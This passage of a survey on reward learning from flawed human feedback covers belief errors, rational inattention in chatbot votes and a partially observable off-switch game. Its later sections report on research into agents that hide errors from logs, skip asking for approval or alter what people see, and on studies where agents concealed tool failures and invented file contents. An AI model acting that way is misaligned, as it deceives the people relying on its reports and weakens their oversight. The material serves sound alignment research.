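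The researchers randomly assigned each person to maps that showed either dry grass or ice. They then gave a random half of the participants a text saying that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, and the other half a text saying that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two paths, dragging points on a planned path to correct it, and placing obstacles that interrupted a plan and forced a new one. The researchers scored this feedback by how close it came to the best paths for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

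The table compares people who read the danger text with those who read the safe one. All figures are in standard deviations:

| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in perceived risk of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Shift towards cautious feedback for each unit of perceived risk | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Shift in feedback by way of perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Remaining shift in feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

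The shift through perceived risk is the product of the two rows above it, and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero on both kinds of map. The researchers found no significant difference between the three types of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem.

The trial shows convincingly that the text changed people's feedback. The evidence that it did so by changing their beliefs is somewhat weaker, because the researchers randomised the text and not the beliefs, although they controlled for each person's earlier answers. The remaining shift in feedback could come from beliefs that a single rating failed to capture, or from participants giving the feedback they thought the text was meant to encourage. The researchers tried to prevent the latter by describing the ground without recommending a path.

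Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on the feedback, but the scoring of their maps suggests what one would learn. Each step loses 1 point and falling into a hole loses 100. On slippery ground, someone on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of falling in, an expected loss of about 33 points. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will therefore walk four extra steps to avoid that tile. If the ground is stable and the reward model is trained on the assumption that she knows this, it will attribute her detour to a dislike of edges strong enough to give up 4 points. A robot trained on this reward function would then take pointless detours on every map.

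Letting people watch the robot might correct such beliefs. But as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may stop the robot before it ever reaches the edge, and so never find out that the edge was safe. The trial also used an unusually stark contrast between safe and dangerous ground, so subtler misconceptions might have smaller effects. (People who see only part of an outcome raise a related problem, even if they believe nothing false.)

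People can be wrong about the AI as well as its surroundings. A labeler who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer a video in which it goes the long way round, while someone with the same goals who thinks it is nimble prefers the short cut. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used priming to change what human participants believed about an agent's capabilities, and the participants' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This complicates RLHF because an agent's abilities change during training, so a belief that was accurate when labeling began may soon be out of date.

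### Fitting the model to people, or people to the model

One response is to infer the false beliefs along with the reward. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) proposes a method that uses people's ratings of a robot's behaviour to estimate both what they want and what they believe about the robot. Gong and Zhang tested it in a simulation and with users misled by the robot's appearance, and report that it recovered the true preferences. Like any method that separates wants from errors, it depends on assumptions about how the two combine.

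The opposite approach is to teach people to behave as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares two models of how people judge short clips of behaviour. The partial-return model assumes they prefer the clip that collects more reward, while the regret model assumes they prefer the clip that is closer to the best possible behaviour. Suppose an agent picks up a coin while walking away from a much larger prize in one clip, and heads straight for the prize without yet reaching it in another. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, and the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

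The researchers taught participants one of these measures, then asked them to compare 50 pairs of clips from a grid world. When participants had learned to judge by regret and the algorithm used the regret model, the inferred reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those inferred from a control group. Chan and colleagues had suggested a stranger kind of training, in which people learn to act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations, because this can reveal more about what they want.

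Training labelers is practical for a company that has its own, and it avoids having to model every quirk. It is less suitable for learning from the public. It also corrects only how people express their preferences, so a labeler who has learned to judge by regret will still judge wrongly if she thinks stable ground is slippery.

### The success of simple models

RLHF has worked better than we would expect if models of human behavior were as fragile as the theorems suggest. InstructGPT relied on the Bradley-Terry model with β fixed at 1, yet labelers preferred its answers to those of a model over a hundred times larger.

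Part of the explanation is that answering a single prompt is a simple problem. The person compares finished answers, so there are no later rewards to discount and no environment to misdescribe, and the theorems about those errors don't apply. They become relevant when people judge an AI agent on a long task, where an early step may not help until much later.

Choosing the best answer is also less demanding than ranking every policy. The theorems about behaviour do not apply directly to comparisons, but the same reasoning suggests that a noisy-chooser model can find the best answer as long as people pick it more often than its rivals. Labelers probably do this for most everyday questions, but the condition fails when they consistently overlook something, such as a factual error in smooth prose.

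Tests like InstructGPT's would not reveal such a failure, because people with the same blind spots judge the finished system. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an expert from using it to find out what she wants. Imitation can be good even when the inferred reward function is not what she really wants, so good imitation is not enough for the second purpose. The success of simple models is therefore strong evidence that they produce behaviour people approve of, but much weaker evidence that they have identified people's preferences.

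The theorems prove that serious errors are possible but don't show how common they are. Measuring that would require knowing people's true reward functions. Chan and colleagues knew them because they simulated the people, and Shaheen and colleagues because they told participants what the goal was. Neither method is available for studying people's own preferences.

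## Limited attention: what votes between chatbot answers reveal

Checking two long chatbot answers properly can take an hour, and few labelers spend that long. Most skim, notice length and confidence, and look more closely only if something seems wrong. Economists model this behaviour as rational inattention, in which people gather only as much information as seems worth the time and effort. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applied the idea to the comparisons used in RLHF.

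### A choice with a cost of looking

Suppose a labeler chooses between answers A and B. Write ω for the evidence that bears on her choice, such as whether a citation in A is real, and u(a, ω) for how good it is to choose answer a given that evidence. P(a | ω) is the probability that she chooses a when the evidence is ω, and P(a) is how often she would choose a across all the evidence she might meet. She sets P(a | ω) to maximise

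E[u(a, ω)] − κ · I

Here I is the mutual information between the evidence and her choice, which is the average of log(P(a | ω) / P(a)). It is 0 if she picks without looking, and it grows as her choices track the evidence more closely. The model subtracts κ from her payoff for each unit of I.

At the maximum, she gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one answer to the other. This requires u(a, ω) − κ · log(P(a | ω) / P(a)) to be the same for A and B. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

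log(P(A | ω) / P(B | ω)) = log(P(A) / P(B)) + (u(A, ω) − u(B, ω)) / κ

or, in shorter notation,

log odds of choosing A = η + β · Δ

Δ is the true reward difference, the one she would arrive at after weighing everything relevant. Her attention, β, is 1/κ, so it is low when the evidence is hard to check. The default tendency η is her leaning before she looks, and Xing also uses it for habits such as picking the answer on the left. If η is 0 and β is the same for every pair of answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In Xing's model, η and β can both vary from pair to pair.

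The derivation covers a labeler facing one particular state of the evidence. Xing assumes without proof that recorded votes have the same form. The theorems depend only on this form, so they also apply if β varies for another reason, such as skill.

### Two reasons for an even split

Suppose two answers differ in reward by 0.1 and the labeler's attention is 1. The log odds that she picks the better answer are 0.1, so she picks it 52.5% of the time. Now suppose one answer contains an invented citation that makes it worse by 2, but checking citations is so tedious that her attention is only 0.05. The log odds are again 0.1. Xing calls the first pair hard because the answers are close and the second hard because the difference is hidden. A standard reward model gives both pairs a gap of 0.1, so it barely penalizes the invented citation.

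An even split can also look more informative than it is. In the Bradley-Terry model, a vote reveals most about the reward gap when its outcome is hardest to predict. But if attention is 0 and there is no default, every vote is a fair coin toss, so its outcome is as hard to predict as possible but reveals nothing about the gap.

### Testing whether any reward fits

Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds of choosing A over B are r(A) − r(B). Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds must therefore add up to zero:

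(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Conversely, if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, some reward function fits all the votes. We can construct it by giving one answer a score of 0 and scoring each of the others by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons that links it to that answer. Every such chain gives the same score because the log odds around each loop add up to zero.

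For example, suppose 73% of voters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, so each preference has log odds of 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds for A over C must then be 2, which means 88% prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, and no reward function fits.

The majorities in this example are consistent, so Xing's test is stricter than a search for majority cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find such cycles is not evidence that there are none. The paper offers a test that can confirm their absence, but votes that pass it could still fail Xing's test.

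Votes pass the loop test if labelers pay equal attention to every pair, because equal attention only rescales the rewards. Votes also pass under some defaults. If labelers give every bulleted answer the same bonus, a reward function fits their votes exactly, but that function includes the bonus. With attention of 1 and a bonus of 1.5, it ranks a bulleted answer above a plain one that is better by 1.

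### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry reward without running such a test. Xing gives an example of what can go wrong. Three answers have true rewards of 2 (A), 1 (B) and 0 (C), there are no defaults, and attention varies between pairs. The letter ε stands for a small number:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds in the votes | Votes for the better answer if ε = 0.1 | Gap in the fitted reward |
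|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% | −0.67ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% | 2.67ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% | 3.33ε |

Every majority favors the better answer, yet the fitted reward puts B above A. When the log odds are small and each pair gets the same number of votes, fitting Bradley-Terry amounts to least squares. With C's score set to 0 and a and b as the scores of A and B, the fit minimises

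(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3.

The log odds add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε around the loop, but under any reward function they must add up to zero. The fit therefore subtracts 5ε/3 from each of the three. This is more than the ε by which A leads B in the votes, so the fit ranks B above A. More votes in the same proportions would not change this, but if people compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. The ranking thus depends partly on how often the developer chose to show each pair.

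The reversal also occurs with larger differences. Xing finds the same order at ε = 0.4, where 60% of voters prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann learner finds the best option as long as the person picks it most often, but their result applies to someone choosing from the whole set at once. It does not carry over to a reward fitted to separate pairs.

### What votes cannot separate

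The votes contain too little information for a more flexible model to solve the problem. If 60% of voters choose A over B, the log odds are about 0.4. A may be better than B, by a gap that depends on attention. A may also be worse by 1, if attention is 1 and a default of 1.4 favors A.

In general, one can pick any rewards and any levels of attention, then set each default to account for whatever they leave unexplained. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof works in a similar way, with the planner accounting for whatever the reward function does not. Xing concludes that neither a larger reward model nor more votes can recover the true rewards unless the learner has some restriction that separates rewards from attention and defaults.

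Without defaults, the majority would favor the better answer whenever attention was above 0, so the votes would be enough to rank the answers but not to measure the gaps between them. In the three-answer example, following the majorities gives the right ranking. Developers can remove the effect of position by randomising which answer appears on the left, but a liking for bullet points is harder to remove.

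### The price of low attention

Xing also calculated how many votes a learner needs just to tell which answer is better. Suppose the gap is either +δ or −δ, there are no defaults, and the learner knows β. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below α, it needs at least

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ · tanh(βδ/2))

votes. The denominator measures how differently a single vote behaves under the two hypotheses. When β is small, it is roughly β²δ²/2, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes. For a gap of 1 and a 5% error rate:

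| Attention | Votes for the better answer | Minimum number of votes | Votes needed if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 324 | about 1,080 |
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The minimum applies to any method of analysing the votes. A related theorem shows that when a learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, the limit also depends on the total information that attention lets through, not on the number of votes. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to pay for a few careful judgements than for hundreds of hurried ones.

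### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for loops in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

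The analysis splits the log odds into a part that a single score per model can represent and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds. Some of this must be noise, since even voters who followed Bradley-Terry exactly would produce small cycles by chance. In 2,000 simulated datasets with such voters, the remainder averaged 2.5% and reached at least 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the datasets (p = 0.008).

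So giving each model a single score cannot fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The corrected loss is roughly what a forecaster would lose by predicting 52% for a pair that really splits evenly. One score per model is therefore a very good summary for ranking chatbots overall.

The evidence that inattention causes the cycles is weak. Xing cautions that the votes mix many prompts and many people, which can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention. A model that is good at code and bad at poetry has no fixed quality across prompts. People with different tastes may also each vote consistently while their combined votes form a cycle. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise), where careful checking takes the most effort, but this difference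 was not significant, and mathematics prompts showed no excess. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the overall result, to p = 0.06.

A draw is poor evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that a language model rated very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but were almost unrelated to how close the two models were in the rankings. Ignoring draws when updating the rankings slightly improved predictions. Many draws probably occur because both models got an easy question right, in which case the answers are close and the draw doesn't suggest a hidden difference.

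### Attention that varies by person

Giving each annotator a separate β is a more common refinement and causes fewer problems. Annotator j's log odds are βⱼ · (r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward function all annotators share. Each annotator's log odds add up to zero around every loop, and different annotators' log odds differ only by a constant factor, so a learner that knows who cast each vote can recover the shared reward function up to scale. But as Liu and colleagues note in their survey, each annotator's β stays fixed across all contexts. The model therefore can't describe someone who checks code line by line but skims history essays.

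The learner also has to know which annotator cast each vote, or at least something about that annotator. Suppose careful annotators compare B with C in the three-answer example, while annotators who are a fifth as attentive judge the two pairs that include A. A reward fitted to the pooled votes would again put B first.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate β, the annotator's rationality, from facts such as age, education and experience with chatbots. They fix one coefficient in the formula for β to set the scale, because votes alone don't determine it. They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Estimated rationality was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and lower for people who were unsure whether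 they had ever used a language model.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of a shared reward function. If older participants' tastes are closer to the average, the model will rate them as more rational even if they are no more careful. The method also gives each reward a margin of error. For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the method treated them as tied. This helps protect against errors from small samples, but not against hidden flaws, because the interval shrinks as votes accumulate even if no one has noticed the flaw.

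Knowing each person's β can help a system decide whom to ask. In simulations with 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) found that always asking the most rational teacher was not the best policy. A likely reason is the one Chan and colleagues gave, that occasional mistakes reveal how strong a preference is. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) adds a way to estimate each β, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets β vary by context as well as by teacher. Attention that varies only between prompts is fairly harmless, since it leaves the ranking of answers within each prompt intact. The reversal occurs when attention varies between pairs of answers to the same prompt.

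If the attention behind each vote were known and there were no defaults, a learner could recover the gap by dividing the log odds by β. Horter and colleagues estimate a β for each comparison by asking a language model how biased the choice looks. Another option is to measure what people do while they decide.

### Response times, gaze and agreement

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence in small, noisy steps. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is the difference in value, and she decides when it reaches a threshold b for either option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the resulting formulas:

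P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

Without the response times, this model is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2b. The times add the most information when preferences are strong, and little when they are weak. With b = 1, a person picks the better option more than 99.7% of the time whether the gap is 3 or 5, so her choices hardly distinguish the two gaps, but she takes about 1.7 times as long to choose when the gap is 3.

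Response times can also reveal haste. A careful person (b = 1) facing a gap of 0.1 and a hasty person (b = 0.1) facing a gap of 1 both pick the better option 55% of the time, but the careful person takes 100 times as long. Response times cannot reveal a flaw that people miss however long they look, because the evidence then hardly drifts and a careful person takes as long as she would over two equally good answers.

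Xing tested the idea on data from a laboratory task in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. How steeply choices depended on the gap, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold between participants. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's size and direction together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the gap's size, and its average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

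Gaze seems to act more like a default. For a given gap between the bars, an extra second looking at one was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one more step of real difference. People may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose, so this doesn't show that looking changes the choice. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) proposes adding eye-tracking data to the reward models used for chatbots.

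Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference of a varied group, even if every voter is anonymous and votes only once. Their proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold b, so it doesn't cover groups whose voters differ in how carefully they decide. They also note that standard datasets for training language models don't record response times.

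In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict larger reward gaps for comparisons that an annotator had decided faster. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data that Bradley-Terry needed. But on MultiPref, a set of real chatbot comparisons that includes the response times of 227 crowdworkers, those times were not a useful signal of preference strength. The workers had also rated the strength of their preferences and written justifications, and the time this took may have obscured how long they spent deciding.

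Agreement between annotators worked better. Each MultiPref comparison has four judgements, and treating agreement among them as a sign of a large gap raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement also depends on attention multiplied by the gap, so it can't be used to detect an invented citation that all four annotators missed. Xing suggests experiments that vary how much time, information and AI assistance labelers get, to measure how much each one raises attention.

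## When the AI knows things the person does not: file deletion and hidden outcomes

A labeler who skims an answer could have found the invented citation by reading more carefully. But an AI often has information she never sees, such as an error message from a program it ran. The original off-switch game leaves this out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* examines what happens when the AI and the person each know something the other doesn't.

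### The file deletion game

A person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. It can run the code, drop it, or ask her whether to go ahead. She can answer yes or no, but the question doesn't tell her which code it is. Dropping the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

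| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she says yes. Their average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still says no on version 1.0, where modern code would crash her computer, and yes on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can reach. Half the time, the AI acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. It does so because legacy code does little harm on version 2.0, and if the AI asked about it, she would block it on version 1.0, where it works.

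The AI can solve the problem by truthfully adding one bit, "legacy" or "modern", to its question. She can then allow the code in exactly the two cases where it works, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI can always ask. They would also average 2 if she told the AI her version number and let it decide, but then it would never need her approval. A designer who wants the off switch to matter should therefore make sure information flows from the AI to the person.

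### When more information means less deference

The paper generalises both solutions. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always leave the decision to her without loss. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask her. Both results hold even if neither knows the full situation. Giving either one more information, or more messages to send, never lowers the best average payoff they can reach together.

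It would be natural to expect the AI to ask more often as the person learns more, but the opposite can happen. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code loses on average whichever type the code is, so she says no. If it is 2, she says yes. The AI does best by always asking, and their average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

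Now suppose she can see the full number. For code B, she should say no on version 1.0 and yes on the other two, which earns 3 + 3 = 6 across the three versions. But she doesn't know which type of code it is, so she would give the same answers about code A. Those answers would earn only −2 + 3 = 1, whereas running code A on every version earns 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The AI therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, for an average of (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3. If it always asked, they could average at most 7/6.

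Learning the full version number made her answers better for code B and worse for code A, so the AI stopped asking about code A. If it could name the type of code, it could go back to always asking, and the average would rise to 5/3.

Extra messages can have the same effect when there are too few of them. In another of the paper's examples, the AI faces one of three situations. It does best by always asking if it can send no information, and it can always ask if it has a separate message for each situation. With only two messages, one of its best strategies is to use them for two rare situations and act without asking in the third, which may cover nearly every case. (With the payoffs as printed, a strategy of always asking does equally well, but a slightly higher payoff in one cell breaks the tie.)

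These reversals don't require a sophisticated person, since someone who never considers why the AI is asking would give the same answers in both file deletion games. But giving such a person more information can lower the average payoff, so the AI may have a reason to keep her less informed.

The paper argues that an AI that bypasses the person only when this is best for her is still a concern, because the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. The AI could also be wrong about the payoffs, so a designer may reasonably prefer an average of 1 with a working off switch to a promised 7/4 without one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also gives priority to a working off switch, and shows that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game. The original paper assumes a single decision, a rational person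 and questions that take none of her time, and it leaves open how often such reversals would occur in practice.

### Evaluators who see only the log

In RLHF, the person judges the AI's work afterwards, often from an incomplete record. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and follows the Boltzmann formula using the value she expects. Standard RLHF treats her judgement of the log as a judgement of the events themselves. If each course of events always leaves the same log, then with unlimited data RLHF learns

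G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

up to a constant. Here s is what really happened, o is the log it leaves, G is the true value, and B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to s′ after reading o. The trained policy maximises G_obs, which is how good its work looks.

Their main example is a software agent that has just installed some graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log, and a failure hidden in this way subtracts 6. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The table shows the results for two combinations of the chance of success and her suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log:

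| What the agent does | True value (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When both figures are 50%, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors. But she correctly values a logged failure at −4, while a hidden failure leaves a log that she values at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, and would do so whenever she sees that log and puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/6.

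Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and if the evaluator also overestimates its results by more on average. Here the overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimate of its performance but achieves less than the best policy. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A suspicious evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt another installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did instead of planning the next steps.

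Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and assigns the best policy a lower apparent value, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, its average underestimate lower, or both. The result also applies to Direct Preference Optimization.

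The theorem assumes that the evaluator's beliefs don't adjust to the policy. If the agent always hides errors, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a failure, and an evaluator who knew this would value it at −5. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, even if she saw nothing. Real evaluators are unlikely to come close to this, particularly while training is still changing the policy.

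### Modelling what the evaluator saw

One remedy is to give the learner information about what the evaluator saw and believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw.

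Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to work out what she values. Her choices reveal only the average value she expects after seeing each log. If two reward functions give the same averages for every log, they produce the same feedback, and no amount of data can tell them apart. Lang and colleagues call the remaining differences the ambiguity, and prove that feedback determines the true values, up to a constant, if and only if there is no ambiguity.

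The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A learner could assign a huge value to succeeding with errors hidden, offset by a low value for succeeding with errors logged, and the agent would keep hiding errors.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that NumPy installed quietly. Here the learner can resolve the ambiguity, because it can learn the value of stopping from the other logs, each of which has only one explanation, and then work out the value of the quiet installation from the average.

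Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, in two settings each. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three of the four settings. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the results on discount factors, where even a tiny error could be ruinous.

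The belief model is hard to obtain, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The learner doesn't need to know exactly which features the evaluator uses. Its own model only has to represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's model allows, and the feedback must leave no ambiguity in the learner's model. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

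### Hiding information for the person's benefit

An AI in an assistance game has no reason to make its work look better than it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with another CUDA installation. The installation succeeds half the time, and logging is initially off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she wouldn't run it, and both players would get 0. With a log she can run it only when the installation has succeeded, so both players average 0.5. The AI therefore turns logging on.

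Yet even an AI that fully shares the person's goals may suppress information. Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and on immediate reward. They find three reasons such an AI might interfere.

One reason is that the AI may have no other way to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one, but only the AI knows which versions will work with her other software. If the AI can only edit the list, it should remove the incompatible versions so that she chooses well even if she takes the list at face value. This reason doesn't apply if the AI has no private information or can tell her everything it knows. It also applies only when each action is considered in isolation. A person who knows the AI's filtering rule learns from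 the shortened list which versions are compatible, and the paper proves that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't withhold information in this sense.

An AI may also interfere with what a person sees to find out what she wants, which is more troubling. A person is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. She cares a little about the processor's brand and a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips, and the AI will later have to make that more important choice for her. If it makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals the stronger preference. The AI shares her goals, but it has shown her something false. It would not need to do this if she could tell it her preference. If the two can communicate fully in both directions, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves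 no interference, even if she takes what she sees at face value and never makes a worse choice just to send a signal.

The last reason is human error, and communication doesn't remove it. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better, so that she expects it to be worth 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the results are:

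| What she reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98.2% either way | 3.93 |

The summary works better because it makes her more careful when little is at stake and barely reduces her care when a lot is at stake. This follows from the Boltzmann formula alone. The paper's more intuitive explanation, that people are more likely to misread a long manual, may well be true, but the calculation doesn't model it.

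Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. She saw one attribute of each product, the AI saw another attribute of some of them, and the AI could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best when it hid four of the five and so made the choice itself. When she was more rational, hiding a product had a drawback, because her knowledge of it went unused. If she was moderately rational, an AI with no private information gained nothing by hiding products, and the best number to hide grew as the AI knew more.

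### Tests on language models

The RLHF theorem is about ideal training with unlimited data, but tests on language models are consistent with it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF-trained models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

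Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models tasks they couldn't complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The user saw only the final report. When the tool for reading a file didn't work, the models failed to mention this in between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-k2) of cases. Some models invented the contents of a file they couldn't download, saved the result and presented it as the downloaded file. The researchers counted a made-up answer as honest if the agent disclosed that it was made up. Changing the prompt reduced the problem only slightly.

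*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports lower rates and an easier remedy. After a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. Agents reported the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly signalled it, which suggests that much of the fabrication happened because agents had to infer that something had gone wrong. Unclear signals can't be the whole explanation, since many of the broken tools in the tests by Guo and colleagues returned error messages. Both studies are evidence that agents misreport what happened, whether by exploiting what the person can't see or by mistake. Neither isolates the effect of RLHF, so they aren't evidence that training on feedback from people with partial views caused the behaviour.

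### What the channel has to carry

An AI that shares the person's goals needs a channel that lets it tell her, before she decides, anything that would change her decision. In the file deletion game, one bit is enough. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real channels will always be good enough, even when the AI can send text messages, because reading takes time and effort and people may not understand the messages.

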